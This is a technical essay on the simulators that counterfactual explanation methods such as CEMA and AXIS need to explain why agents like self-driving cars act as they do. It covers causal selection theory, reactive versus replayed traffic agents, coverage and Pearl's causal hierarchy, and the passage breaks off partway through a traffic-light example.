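# Simulators for counterfactual explanation of multi-agent behaviour: what they must do and how to build them

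## Explaining an agent's action by simulating alternatives

Explainable artificial intelligence aims to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to the people who use, test or regulate them. Much of this work explains a single output of a single model. A saliency map, for instance, marks the parts of an image that most affected its classification. Agents that act over time and among other agents, such as self-driving cars or trading algorithms, need a different kind of explanation. A passenger who wants to know why her car has just changed lanes usually wants to hear about the other cars or where her own car is going, and a map of neural network activations won't help her much. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call an answer in these everyday terms an action explanation.

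A program can find such an explanation by going back to a moment before the action, simulating what follows many times, and recording whether the agent still takes the same action in each run. If the car keeps to its lane in nearly every run where nobody cuts in front of it, the cutting-in is a good candidate for the cause. Two methods that work this way, CEMA (2024) and AXIS (2026), come from largely the same group at the University of Edinburgh. Both need a simulator, which here means any program that produces future states of the whole scene, including the other agents' behaviour, from a given starting point.

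### The driving scene and the formal setting

The papers on CEMA and AXIS use the same traffic scene. A self-driving car, vehicle 0, is heading for a destination straight ahead, beyond a junction. Vehicle 1, which is initially faster, moves right into vehicle 0's lane, ahead of it, and then slows down to turn right at the junction. Vehicle 0 then changes to the left lane. This lane change is the action to explain, so vehicle 0 is called the ego agent.

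The AXIS paper models situations like this as a partially observable stochastic game. "Game" means only that several agents act at once, each with its own reward. The agents need not see everything, and chance may play a part both in what they do and in what happens next. Time runs in discrete steps, and the model has these parts:

| Term | Symbol | In the driving scene |
|---|---|---|
| Joint state | $s_t$ | Position, heading and speed of every vehicle at step $t$ |
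| Observation | $o^i_t$ | What vehicle $i$ perceives at step $t$, with probability $p(o^i_t \mid s_t)$ |
| Action | $a^i_t$ | Acceleration and steering of vehicle $i$ |
| Policy | $\pi^i$ | Vehicle $i$'s rule for choosing actions: a probability for each action, given everything it has observed so far |
| Joint policy | $\pi$ | The policies of all the vehicles taken together |
| Transition function | $T$ | The probability of each next joint state, given the current one and the actions of all vehicles |
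| Reward | $R^i$ | A score for vehicle $i$, with components such as time to the destination, acceleration and collisions |

Each agent also has a goal, such as a destination, which the other agents cannot observe. Vehicle 0 sees vehicle 1 change lanes and brake, and has to infer from this that vehicle 1 intends to turn right.

From these parts one can write down how probable any course of events is. With $s_{1:t}$ for the sequence of joint states from step 1 to step $t$, the AXIS paper gives:

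$$p(s_{1:t}) = \prod_{n=1}^{t-1} \int_{\mathcal{O}} \int_{\mathcal{A}} T(s_{n+1} \mid s_n, a_n)\, \pi(a_n \mid o_{1:n})\, p(o_n \mid s_n)\, \mathrm{d}o_n\, \mathrm{d}a_n$$

The probability of the sequence is a product with one factor per step. To get the factor for step $n$, we consider every combination of observations the agents might have made in state $s_n$ and actions they might then have chosen. For each combination, we multiply the probability that the agents made those observations, the probability that they then chose those actions, and the probability that the world then moved to $s_{n+1}$. The two integrals add up these products because a list of states does not specify which observations and actions produced it.

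The formula is slightly imprecise in two ways. It takes the first state as given, and it puts the integrals over observations inside the product. Strictly, they belong outside, because a policy may depend on the whole history of observations. Neither imprecision changes what the three factors mean.

In this model, each agent chooses its action independently given its own observations, so the joint policy in the middle factor is a product, $\pi(a_n \mid o_{1:n}) = \prod_i \pi^i(a^i_n \mid o^i_{1:n})$. Agents therefore affect each other only through the state. When vehicle 1 brakes, the joint state changes, vehicle 0 observes the change, and its policy gives more probability to steering left.

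This distribution covers the drive that happened and every drive that could have happened. A simulator samples from it, or an approximation of it, starting at any joint state the user picks. A rollout is one such sample, running from the starting time to an end time.

### Which causes people pick

Rollouts alone do not determine which causes belong in an explanation. The lane change depended on vehicle 1's braking, but it also depended on the left lane being free and on the road having a left lane, which people would not normally mention. Psychologists call the problem of singling out one of many contributing causes "causal selection". CEMA and AXIS both base their solution on a psychological theory, the counterfactual effect size model.

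The model goes back to *When do we think that X caused Y?* (Quillien, 2020), which starts from the observation that people blame a forest fire on the lit match and leave out the oxygen that fed it. Quillien proposes that causal judgement exists to find "portable" causes. *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* (Quillien and Lucas, 2023) similarly describes a useful cause as one that led to its effect in a way that did not depend on the peculiarities of the case. Oxygen fails that test because it is so often present without a fire. To notice this, a person has to imagine both the situation without oxygen and situations where the oxygen stays but the lightning or the match is missing.

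The theory of Quillien and Lucas has two parts, the first about which alternatives people imagine. They favour alternatives that are likely in general and also close to what actually happened. Formally, for each basic variable $X$ in a person's picture of the situation (each one that no other variable in the picture determines), the chance that she imagines it taking the value $x$ is

$$SP(X = x) = s\,\delta(x) + (1 - s)\Pr(x)$$

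where $\delta(x)$ is 1 if $X$ really had the value $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $\Pr(x)$ is the ordinary probability of $x$. The number $s$, between 0 and 1, is a stability parameter. With probability $s$ the person copies the actual value, and otherwise she draws afresh.

The running example is a game in which a player draws one ball from a box with one green and nine black balls, and another from a box with four blue and six black. She wins only if both balls are coloured. Alice draws green and blue, and wins. With $s = 0.5$, green turns up in the imagined rounds with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55$, and blue with probability 0.7.

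The second part of the theory is that people judge a factor to be a cause to the extent that it correlates with the outcome across the alternatives. In Alice's game, the correlation with winning is about 0.72 for the green ball and 0.52 for the blue one. The blue ball is present in most of the imagined rounds, so the result depends mostly on the green ball, and the theory predicts that people will give green more of the credit. The AXIS paper illustrates the same logic with a drunk driver who hits a tree. Across similar nights on similar roads, crashes depend on whether the driver is drunk, and a drunk driver still crashes if that tree is removed.

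Correlation is a shortcut for the full definition, which is the standardised average change in the outcome when one intervenes on the candidate cause, across many imagined backgrounds. Intervening means forcing a variable to a value, regardless of what would normally have determined it. The two measures agree only when nothing influences both the cause and the outcome, and the outcome does not influence the cause. Quillien and Lucas chose experiments that meet these conditions, but traffic may not. For example, a queue of stationary cars ahead could make vehicle 1 brake and also send vehicle 0 into the left lane. Using the correlation would then attribute some of the queue's effect to the braking.

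The model predicts people's average judgements well. Quillien and Lucas found that it fitted nine existing sets of judgements, although a version with $s = 0$, which ignores what actually happened, also did reasonably on those data. In new experiments designed to separate the two versions, $s = 0.73$ fitted best. *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, by Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, later tested the model on a harder problem, in which 47 students reasoned about chains of hormones in mice where causes work only some of the time. The fitted model correlated at about 0.95 with the average causal selection judgements. For individual students the correlation was only 0.73, and the typical stability parameter $s$ was only about 0.26, with wide variation between students. An explanation built on this model is therefore a reasonable guess at what people in general would pick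 out, but a weaker guess at what any one passenger would.

### CEMA: sample many futures and compare them

In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned the theory into an algorithm, CEMA. It uses a probabilistic model to run the scene forward and looks for causes in the output. It does not need the usual structural causal model, a set of equations giving each variable as a function of its causes and some noise. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues argue that such a model is hard to write down in full for a busy road, may grow too large to handle, and may need frequent recomputing as the situation changes.

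Suppose the passenger asks why the car changed lanes. CEMA then proceeds as follows.

1. It takes the question in coded form, as a description of the queried action with a start step $u$ and an end step $v$. (The experimenters coded the questions by hand.)
2. It picks an earlier step $\tau \le u$ and discards everything that happened after it, so that the lane change has not yet taken place.
3. It simulates $K$ futures from $\tau$. In the experiments $K$ was 100.
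4. For each future it records the ego's reward, component by component, and sets a marker $y$ to 1 if the lane change occurs in that future and to 0 if it doesn't.

The result is a table of a hundred drives that have the same past. Vehicle 0 changes lanes in some drives and stays in its lane in others, and CEMA compares the two groups in two ways.

For a reason in terms of goals, which the authors call a teleological explanation, it takes the average reward in the futures with the lane change and subtracts the average in the futures without:

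$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid y = 1] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid y = 0]$$

Since $r$ is a list of components, the difference is also a list, and CEMA ranks the components by the absolute size of their differences. Suppose the drives with a lane change reach the destination in 12 seconds on average and the others in 15, while the other components are about the same. Time to the goal then ranks first, and the explanation is that changing lanes gets the car there sooner. CEMA actually gave that explanation for this scene.

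To give a mechanistic explanation, which cites the actions of other vehicles as causes, CEMA first describes each simulated drive by yes-or-no features, such as whether vehicle 1 decelerates on average, whether it is slower than the ego, whether it stops, and whether a given manoeuvre takes up most of its time. It then fits a logistic regression that predicts $y$ from these features, and uses the weights as effect sizes. A feature that tends to occur with the lane change across the hundred drives gets a large positive weight. The regression thus applies the correlational part of the psychological theory to many candidate causes at once.

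CEMA splits each drive at $u$, the step where the queried action began, and fits a separate regression to each part, because averaging over the whole drive would hide some causes. In the driving scene, vehicle 1 is fast at first and slow later, and these speeds could cancel out in the average. The regression for the earlier part highlighted that a faster vehicle 1 had cut in, and the one for the later part that it was slowing down.

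How far CEMA rolls back time depends on the kind of explanation. To explain the lane change by the ego's goals, it goes back to just before the lane change ($\tau = u$), because the relevant rewards depend only on what the ego does from then on. To find causes among the other vehicles, it goes back to the start of the ego's previous action, which erases that action as well. It has to go back further because in every rollout that began at $u$, vehicle 1 would already have cut in, and a feature that never varies cannot correlate with anything. The experiments also limited the rollback to between 2 seconds (the interval at which the ego's planner makes a new plan) and 5 seconds. Anything that happened before the rollback point is the same in all hundred futures, so it cannot appear in the explanation, even if it was important.

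For the same reason the simulator has to produce some drives in which events go differently. The planner that supplied the predictions, IGP2, sometimes gave nearly zero probability to things the other vehicles could have done. The authors therefore smoothed its predictions. If it gives the $d$ possible trajectories of a vehicle the probabilities $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_d$, CEMA uses

$$\phi_i = \frac{\theta_i + \alpha}{1 + d\alpha}$$

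with $\alpha = 0.1$. Among three trajectories, one that the planner had ruled out entirely now comes up about 8 per cent of the time. The authors assume that any simulator used with CEMA gives alternatives of this kind a non-zero probability, a property that goes by the name of coverage below.

CEMA doesn't force any event to happen in its simulations. It simulates what the model predicts the vehicles might do, then sorts the results. It answers even a direct what-if question, such as what would have happened had vehicle 1 not changed lanes, from the simulated drives in which vehicle 1 happened not to change lanes. The worry about confounding therefore applies to CEMA's regression. The later part of each drive adds another problem, because it includes what vehicle 1 does after the ego has started to change lanes. Some of that behaviour may be a reaction to the lane change, and the regression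 cannot distinguish reactions from causes.

### AXIS: a language model chooses what to change

AXIS (Agentic eXplanations via Interrogative Simulation) keeps the psychological theory and the rollback but uses a large language model for much of the rest. The user types a question in ordinary English. The language model then proposes changes to the scene, the simulator runs the changed scenes, and the language model writes the explanation from the results.

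The language model cannot send the simulator free text. It has four queries to choose from:

| Query | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `add` | Puts in a new agent with a given starting state and goal | A new car at one point, heading for another |
| `remove` | Takes an agent out from the start of the simulation | The scene without vehicle 1 |
| `whatif` | Makes an agent carry out a given behaviour from a given time | Vehicle 0 stays in its lane from step 40 |
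| `what` | Returns an agent's state and action at a given time | What vehicle 1 was doing at step 40 |

The first three are interventions. `what` only looks something up, in the record or in a simulated future.

AXIS first converts the ego's observations up to the time of the question into text, along with a list of the visible vehicles' actions and, optionally, a description of the road. It gives this text to the language model with the user's question. Up to ten rounds follow. In each, the language model generates one query. The simulator truncates the record to the time named in the query (or runs forward if that time is in the future), overrides the agent's policy if the query requires it, and simulates the scene to the end. AXIS adds the new states, actions and rewards to the conversation as text, and the language model drafts an explanation from everything so far. The language model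 can end the rounds early by generating DONE instead of a query. AXIS then prompts it to combine the whole exchange into the answer that the user sees.

The paper's example trace uses the driving scene. A `what` query shows that vehicle 1 was changing lanes to the right at step 40. When `remove` deletes vehicle 1, vehicle 0 stays in its lane, so vehicle 0's lane change was a response to vehicle 1. When `whatif` keeps vehicle 0 in its lane, the drive is worse on safety, separation and efficiency. Another `what` query shows that a third vehicle was only giving way, and the language model classes it as irrelevant. The final answer is that vehicle 0 moved left because vehicle 1's lane change had blocked its path and slowed it down. Without the simulator, one of the same language models had attributed vehicle 0's move to vehicle 1 moving ahead and "creating space", which is nearly the opposite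 of what happened.

CEMA simulates a hundred futures and computes a statistic over them. AXIS, in its published algorithm, simulates one future per query, and the language models needed about five rounds on average, so it uses only a handful of rollouts. It computes no correlations. The causes are weighed inside the language model, so nobody can check the weighing as they could check a regression weight. However, AXIS does not rely on chance to produce the alternatives, because its queries specify them. CEMA needs a probabilistic model, a requirement that Gyevnár and colleagues note is not always easy to meet. For AXIS, a simulator with no randomness would presumably be enough, provided that it lets someone else take over an agent's controls.

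What AXIS can discover also depends on which interventions the language model proposes. Models with up to 7 billion parameters proposed no meaningful ones and copied text from the context instead.

### Macro actions

The language model and the driving simulator represent actions differently. The simulator runs at 20 steps per second, and each action is a pair of real numbers, one for acceleration and one for steering, so five seconds of driving by one vehicle is a hundred pairs. The simulator cannot execute an instruction such as "change lanes". A language model reads long lists of numbers poorly, and it would be even worse at writing a hundred plausible steering values.

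A macro action, which the reinforcement learning literature calls an option, is a named stretch of behaviour defined by a set of states in which it may begin, a set of states in which it ends, and a policy that the agent follows in between. The preprint of *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) gives the lane change as an example. It may begin when there is no vehicle in the neighbouring lane, and it ends when the ego vehicle is in that lane. In between, its policy sets the steering and acceleration.

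When the language model in AXIS generates a `whatif` query naming a lane change, the simulator runs the policy with that name in place of the agent's own. After a simulated drive, AXIS compares each vehicle's numbers with the start and end conditions of the macro actions until it finds a match. It then reports, for example, "changes lane left, from step 40 to step 62" instead of the numbers. The macro actions for driving were continue, change left, change right, exit and stop. CEMA uses the same set as features for its regression and to recognise whether the queried action has occurred.

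Someone has to supply this vocabulary, and it limits which alternatives AXIS can test. With these five macro actions, a language model can make vehicle 1 stop but not brake half as hard, so AXIS cannot test whether the lane change depended on how sharply vehicle 1 slowed. The preprint also reports trying a finer set, made of runs of acceleration, deceleration and turning, and raises the possibility of learning macro actions from data.

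### The assumption about the simulator

All of this assumes that the simulated drives resemble what would really have happened. The AXIS paper states that its method's main assumption is the existence of a simulator that approximates both the transition function (how the world responds to actions) and the joint policy (how all the agents choose their actions). CEMA makes the same assumption by requiring a probability distribution over future joint states given what has happened so far.

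The AXIS paper briefly describes two ways to build such a simulator. If data is available, one could train a model with adjustable parameters to predict future trajectories; otherwise, one could use a range of algorithms for modelling other agents and for planning. The CEMA paper lists similar models as suitable: a stochastic planner, a trained joint policy, or an autoregressive model (one that predicts each step from the steps before it) trained on observational data.

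The preprint describes the requirement in more practical terms, as the ability to override an agent's policy and force certain actions, and to roll the environment forward from a chosen joint state. Gyevnár and colleagues point out that most environments for training multi-agent reinforcement learning already meet this requirement once they come with trained policies. Their own experiments used planning, in a two-dimensional driving simulator where search algorithms from IGP2 control the vehicles. Neither paper tests a simulator learned from recorded data.

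## What the simulator has to do, and why it needs both dynamics and policies

In their preprint, Gyevnár and colleagues ask that a simulator be able to override policies and roll the scene forward. These two abilities are not quite enough, because CEMA and AXIS also rely on things that their driving simulator happened to provide. The table shows what goes wrong in the driving scene when a simulator fails to meet each requirement.

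| The simulator must | Otherwise |
|---|---|
| Restart from an earlier moment | Every run begins after the lane change, or so early that the two cars may never meet |
| Approximate the transition function | Cars stop too soon or too late, so the simulated cost of staying in the lane is wrong |
| Approximate the joint policy, with agents that react to each other | Vehicle 0 changes lanes even when vehicle 1 is gone |
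| Accept an override of one agent | Nobody can test "what if vehicle 0 had stayed in its lane?" unless it happens to stay there in some run |
| Cover the alternatives | Vehicle 1 brakes in every run, so its braking correlates with nothing |
| Return rewards and readable features | The output is a list of coordinates, from which nobody can read a reason |
| Run often enough at a bearable cost | A fluke in a single run looks like a cause |

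### Restoring an earlier moment

Restoring the cars' positions and speeds is easy if they were recorded, but a policy may also depend on earlier observations and on the agent's goal. Suppose vehicle 0's planner has observed vehicle 1 for three seconds and inferred that it will turn right. If a restart wipes the planner's memory, that inference is lost, and vehicle 0 may behave differently than it would have with its memory intact.

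The other vehicles' goals are harder to restore, because they stay hidden even in the experiments of Gyevnar and colleagues, where the ego observes the full state of every vehicle. The planner, IGP2, therefore samples a new goal and a matching trajectory for each of the other vehicles in every simulation. From the same recorded past, vehicle 1 heads for the right turn in some rollouts and goes straight on in others. CEMA depends on this variation, but the variation is less useful for a question about this particular drive, because the real vehicle 1 had only one destination.

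### Right physics with replayed agents

A simulator needs a joint policy even if its physics is perfect. If every vehicle repeats its recorded motion, deleting vehicle 1 has no effect on vehicle 0, which still moves left at the recorded moment. A language model given this result would reasonably infer that vehicle 1 had nothing to do with the lane change, and the same test would rule out every other candidate cause.

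Some simulators run a policy for the ego vehicle and replay the recorded paths of the others, whatever the ego does. *DriveMLP* (2026) trains driving policies in this way. The `remove` query now works, because vehicle 0 can respond to the empty road. But a `whatif` query about vehicle 0 still goes wrong. If vehicle 0 brakes in the lane it left in the recording, a replayed car behind may drive into it. The simulated rewards then make staying in the lane look dangerous, and the explanation cites a crash that an attentive driver would have prevented.

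Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, measured how often this happens. In 2,636 scenes from recorded drives, they gave the self-driving car a path that differed from the recorded one and replayed the other vehicles as recorded. At least one of those vehicles collided with the car in 83.46 per cent of the scenes. They had picked scenes where others need to react, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary traffic, but questions about merging or giving way tend to create such scenes. With replay, an average of 0.98 vehicles per scene were at fault in a collision with the car, compared with 0.14 when the best learned model controlled the other vehicles.

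Replay can be appropriate when the aim is to train or measure the ego alone. The training reward in *DriveMLP* uses the recorded expert drive as a reference, which would no longer make sense if the other cars responded to the ego. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes reactive agents as essential for training, but replays the other vehicles during testing so that errors in modelling them don't affect the ego's score. Replay doesn't suit action explanations, because they are about how the agents affect each other, and replay removes those effects.

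What the agents can do when they react also matters. *nuPlan-R* (2025) compares learned agents with the intelligent driver model, a rule that sets a car's acceleration from its own speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference between the two cars' speeds. If this rule drove vehicle 0, the car would slow down behind vehicle 1 and speed up once vehicle 1 was removed. It would never change lanes, because the rule only controls speed. The ego's modelled policy therefore has to be capable of the queried action.

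Simulated responses are hard to check, because a recording shows only how other drivers responded to what the ego really did. *ReactDrive* (2026), a learned driving simulator, therefore asked people to compare simulated responses in pairs without knowing which model had produced them. People preferred *ReactDrive*'s responses in 96.0 per cent of 623 comparisons. This is evidence that the responses look sensible, but real drivers might have done something else that looks equally sensible.

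### Right policies with wrong physics

Now suppose the policies are right but the simulated brakes are twice as strong as the real ones. Vehicle 0 is travelling at 20 metres per second, and vehicle 1 has stopped 35 metres ahead to let a pedestrian cross before turning. A car that brakes at a constant rate $a$ from speed $v$ needs $v^2/2a$ metres to stop. On the real, wet road, $a$ is 4 m/s², so vehicle 0 needs 50 metres and would hit vehicle 1 if it stayed in its lane. In the simulator, $a$ is 8 m/s², so vehicle 0 stops after 25 metres, 10 metres short of vehicle 1.

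No drive in this simulator contains a crash, whether or not the car changes lanes, so CEMA finds no difference in the collision component. Time to the destination ranks first, and the passenger hears that the car changed lanes to get there sooner, even though it would have crashed if it had stayed in its lane.

The mechanistic explanation might still be correct, since the simulated vehicle 0 may change lanes when vehicle 1 brakes and keep its lane otherwise. But we can't rely on this, because wrong physics soon produces observations that would never have occurred, and after a few seconds even a perfect copy of the policy is responding to the wrong situation.

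### An effect in two parts

In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) provide a way to split the effect of one action into a part that passes through the agents' later choices and a part that passes through the state of the world, and to measure each part. In one of their examples, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a simulated patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. Holding the episode's chance factors fixed, they estimate that the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82 if the clinician had overruled the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead of mechanical ventilation.

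To split the 0.82, they consider an imaginary case halfway between the two. Here the treatment at step 10 stays as it was, but from then on the clinician and the AI choose what they would have chosen after the switch to vasopressors. Let $Y$ be the recorded outcome (0, for failure), $Y_{\text{mid}}$ the expected outcome in the halfway case, and $Y_{\text{alt}}$ the expected outcome after the switch. Then

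$$Y_{\text{alt}} - Y = (Y_{\text{mid}} - Y) + (Y_{\text{alt}} - Y_{\text{mid}})$$

The first bracket is the effect through the agents, about 0.374 (45.6 per cent of the total). The second is the effect through the patient's state, about 0.446 (54.4 per cent). These shares come from one simulated episode and will differ in others, but here a simulator that modelled either the patient's physiology or the doctors' behaviour wrongly could misjudge roughly half of the effect.

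Replay can get the second part wrong too. Replaying the doctors' later actions measures what Triantafyllou and colleagues call the state-specific effect, which is the effect of the switch when everyone's later actions stay as recorded. They found a case in which this effect and the agents' part do not add up to the total. This makes sense because what a drug does for a patient may depend on what the doctors give next. Traffic simulators that replay recorded paths are even cruder, since they fix the cars' positions as well as their actions.

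### How the modelled policies change the ranking of causes

A simulator can get the ego's response to every event right and still rank the causes wrongly if it simulates the events at the wrong frequencies. Suppose vehicle 1 brakes with probability 0.6. Vehicle 0 changes lanes with probability 0.9 if vehicle 1 brakes and 0.1 if it doesn't. Braking therefore raises the probability of a lane change by 0.8.

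The standardised measure of Quillien, on which CEMA and AXIS build, rescales this difference by the standard deviations of the cause and the effect. For a yes-or-no event with probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The overall probability of a lane change is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$, so the measure, which here equals the correlation, is

$$0.8 \times \frac{\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{\sqrt{0.58 \times 0.42}} \approx 0.79$$

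If vehicle 1 instead brakes with probability 0.95 and vehicle 0's policy stays the same, braking still makes a difference of 0.8, but the correlation drops to about 0.50. Most of the variation in vehicle 0's behaviour is now unrelated to braking, because vehicle 1 nearly always brakes. If vehicle 1 always brakes, the correlation is undefined, because its formula divides by a standard deviation of zero.

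Adding a second cause shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose the left lane is free with probability 0.9, independently of what vehicle 1 does, and vehicle 0 never moves into an occupied lane. When the lane is free, vehicle 0 always changes lanes if vehicle 1 brakes, and does so with probability 1/9 if vehicle 1 doesn't brake. The overall probability of a lane change is then the same as before, 0.9 if vehicle 1 brakes and 0.1 if it doesn't.

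| Probability that vehicle 1 brakes | Correlation of braking with the lane change | Correlation of a free left lane with the lane change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 1 | undefined | 1.00 |

In the first row, the explanation is that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1 braked. In the other two, it is that the left lane was free, which would be an odd explanation to give a passenger. Vehicle 0 follows the same rule in all three rows, and only the modelled policy of vehicle 1 differs.

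The point at which the simulation restarts has a similar effect. Even with perfect policies, the probability that vehicle 1 will brake might be 0.6 three seconds before the lane change and 0.95 one second before it, when vehicle 1 is already close to its turn. Restarting later can therefore lower a cause's ranking simply because the cause had become predictable by then.

This affects CEMA less than the example suggests, because CEMA ranks causes by logistic regression weights. With braking as the only feature, the weight is the difference in log-odds, $\ln(0.9/0.1) - \ln(0.1/0.9) \approx 4.4$, whether vehicle 1 brakes 60 or 95 per cent of the time. This may help to explain why Gyevnar and colleagues saw little change in the weights when they made the predictions for other vehicles more uniform. But at 95 per cent, a hundred rollouts contain on average only five without braking, and the chance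 that vehicle 0 keeps its lane in all five is $0.9^5$, or about 59 per cent. When that happens, the regression has no finite best weight unless it penalises large weights, and with a penalty the weight does depend on how often vehicle 1 braked. According to Quillien and Lucas, people's judgements also depend on how common a cause is, so a ranking that ignores this departs from the theory that CEMA set out to follow.

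### Sampling futures and overriding an agent

CEMA and AXIS need different things from the simulator. CEMA only samples futures, so a forecasting model that nobody can steer would be enough. To answer a what-if question, CEMA picks a sampled drive that contains the imagined action, finds the period when the real and imagined actions overlap, and reports what the ego does during that period.

AXIS has to take over one vehicle partway through a simulation while the others keep following their own policies. Finding an event with a 5 per cent probability takes twenty rollouts on average by sampling, but only one with an override.

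An override can go wrong if the other agents respond to it before it happens. Some models generate the entire future motion of all vehicles at once. If someone fixes vehicle 0's path in such a model beforehand, another car may make room before vehicle 0 has moved. The usual remedy, according to *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), is to separate the controlled vehicle from the others and replan the others' motion from what has already happened.

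Zhang and colleagues test models in this way, feeding in the self-driving car's path step by step. They found that the other vehicles generally reacted better when the model replanned more than once a second, but very frequent replanning let small errors build up in some models.

They also ran the same models with no outside input, so that each model steered the self-driving car as well. One of them, SMART, then produced 0.0125 at-fault collisions with the car per scene, compared with 0.1419 when the car's path came from outside. Part of this elevenfold increase must come from the paths themselves, which Zhang and colleagues had chosen to cause conflict. But a model that steers every vehicle also has an easier task, because the self-driving car always does what the model predicts and the model can coordinate the other vehicles with it. A model that does well at the kind of simulation CEMA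 needs may therefore do much worse at the kind AXIS needs.

### Coverage

Gyevnár and colleagues write that "any reasonably expressive algorithm" would provide coverage, meaning a non-zero probability for the alternatives that CEMA compares. In the AXIS paper, Gyevnár and colleagues are more cautious, writing that CEMA's need for a probabilistic model is "not always easy to satisfy".

The two remarks don't strictly contradict each other, since the first is about what a probabilistic model covers and the second is about whether one can get such a model. A simulator without randomness, for instance, would give CEMA the same drive a hundred times. But the first remark is too optimistic even when a model is available. An expressive model can represent a wide range of behaviour, but how much of that range it covers depends on the probabilities it assigns. This is why CEMA needed additive smoothing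 even with a planner as expressive as IGP2.

Smoothing works only on the trajectories that the planner has listed, and IGP2 predicts at most three for each vehicle. If vehicle 1 does not swerve to avoid a cyclist in any of them, smoothing cannot add that behaviour.

A non-zero probability may also be too small to be useful. If an alternative has a probability of 1 per cent, a set of a hundred rollouts has a 37 per cent chance of not containing it. If an explanation depends on three vehicles each independently doing something with a probability of 8 per cent, the combination occurs about once in 2,000 rollouts. It is sensible to count how many rollouts contain each alternative before trusting the ranking.

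Forcing a rare event, as AXIS does, may put the modelled drivers in situations that their policies were not built for.

### Readable output and enough runs

To explain an action by the ego's goals, CEMA needs a reward split into components, because a single total would show that changing lanes was better but not in what respect. A planner such as IGP2 already has these components, but for a simulator trained only on recorded human driving, someone would have to choose them.

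Gyevnar and colleagues leave the design of the yes-or-no features to whoever applies CEMA to a new domain, a step they consider crucial. A bad choice can hide a cause even when the simulator is perfect. For example, CEMA splits each drive into two parts and averages the car's acceleration over each. If a car brakes sharply and then speeds up again within one part, its average acceleration may be near zero, and CEMA then records that it kept its speed.

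The number of rollouts matters because chance affects each one. To answer a "why" question, CEMA generates two sets of a hundred, because its two kinds of explanation need rollouts that start at different moments. The experiments ran on an ordinary desktop computer with no graphics processor, but adding vehicles adds features to compare. A version of the lane-change scene with 20 vehicles had 180 features, more than the hundred rollouts in each set.

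AXIS needs far fewer runs, but each one affects its explanation more. If a `whatif` query stops vehicle 1 from braking in the example above, vehicle 0 still changes lanes with probability 0.1, and a single run in which it does would suggest that the braking made no difference. Repeating each query a few times would reduce this risk but take more time, especially if the planner is slow.

### The agent's model and the world

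The requirement that a simulator "approximate" the dynamics and the policies doesn't specify whether it should match the real world or the predictions the agent used when it chose its action. Matching the real world shows what would have followed from a different action, while matching the agent's predictions shows why it acted as it did.

Suppose the road is wet, but vehicle 0's planner assumes dry-road braking. It predicts that the car could stop safely behind vehicle 1, and it changes lanes only to save time. A simulator that also makes the brakes too strong gives the right answer to "why did you change lanes?" but the wrong answer to "what would have happened if you had stayed?", because it shows the car stopping safely when it would have crashed.

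Hidden objects create the same gap. In one of the test scenes for AXIS, a building blocks the ego's view of part of a junction. The ego sees another car stop although it has priority, infers that a third vehicle is behind the building, and stops too. If the other car had instead broken down and nobody was behind the building, the ego would still stop, but a simulator that let it plan from the true state of the junction would show it driving on. To reproduce the stop, the simulator has to give the ego's policy only what the ego could see and let it wrongly infer a third vehicle.

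CEMA mostly simulates the world as the agent models it, because it samples from the ego planner's own predictions of what the other vehicles will do. Smoothing makes it less faithful to the agent's reasoning, since it gives some probability to manoeuvres that the planner had ruled out and that played no part in its choice. Gyevnár and colleagues define the simulator for AXIS by the true transition function and joint policy, so it represents the actual world. The published experiments could hardly reveal a difference between the planner's physics and the world's, because the "real" drives also took place in a simple simulator. With a real car on a real road, the right model depends on who wants the explanation. A passenger who wants to know the car's reasons needs the planner's model, mistakes included, while an accident investigator also needs the best available model of the road.

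## Prediction, intervention and counterfactual: what each question requires

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions in a hierarchy with three levels. The lowest level is prediction, which means inferring what probably goes along with something one has seen. The second is intervention, which means working out what would happen if somebody forced a variable to a chosen value. The highest is the counterfactual in the strict sense, which means working out how one past episode would have gone if one thing had been different and chance had played out as it did.

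| Question | In the driving scene | What a simulator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Vehicle 1 is braking. How likely is vehicle 0 to change lanes? | The right probabilities for whole courses of events |
| Intervention | Somebody makes vehicle 1 brake. How likely is vehicle 0 to change lanes? | A transition function and policies that remain right when one of the policies is overridden |
| Strict counterfactual | Vehicle 1 braked and vehicle 0 changed lanes. Would vehicle 0 have done so on that occasion if vehicle 1 had kept its speed? | All of this, plus a model of how chance enters and an estimate of that episode's chance factors |

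CEMA works at the level of prediction, because it only samples and correlates, and AXIS at the level of intervention, because it overrides an agent or changes the scene. Neither method answers strict counterfactual questions, since both discard what was recorded after the rollback point and redraw random events from there.

The discarded part of the record is evidence about how chance events turned out. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, make the same distinction for medical treatment. An estimate of how a patient would fare under a different treatment policy can use only her condition before the first treatment, but it is a strict counterfactual only if it also uses what happened to her afterwards.

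### A traffic light that nobody recorded

Suppose vehicles 0 and 1 approach a junction in separate lanes. Both drivers can see a traffic light, which is red half the time, but the simulator's output doesn't include it. Each vehicle brakes with probability 0.9 if the light is red and 0.1 if it is green. Neither vehicle affects the other.

Vehicle 1 brakes half the time, since $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. When it does, the light is red with probability $0.45/0.5 = 0.9$. The probability that vehicle 0 is braking too is therefore

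$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

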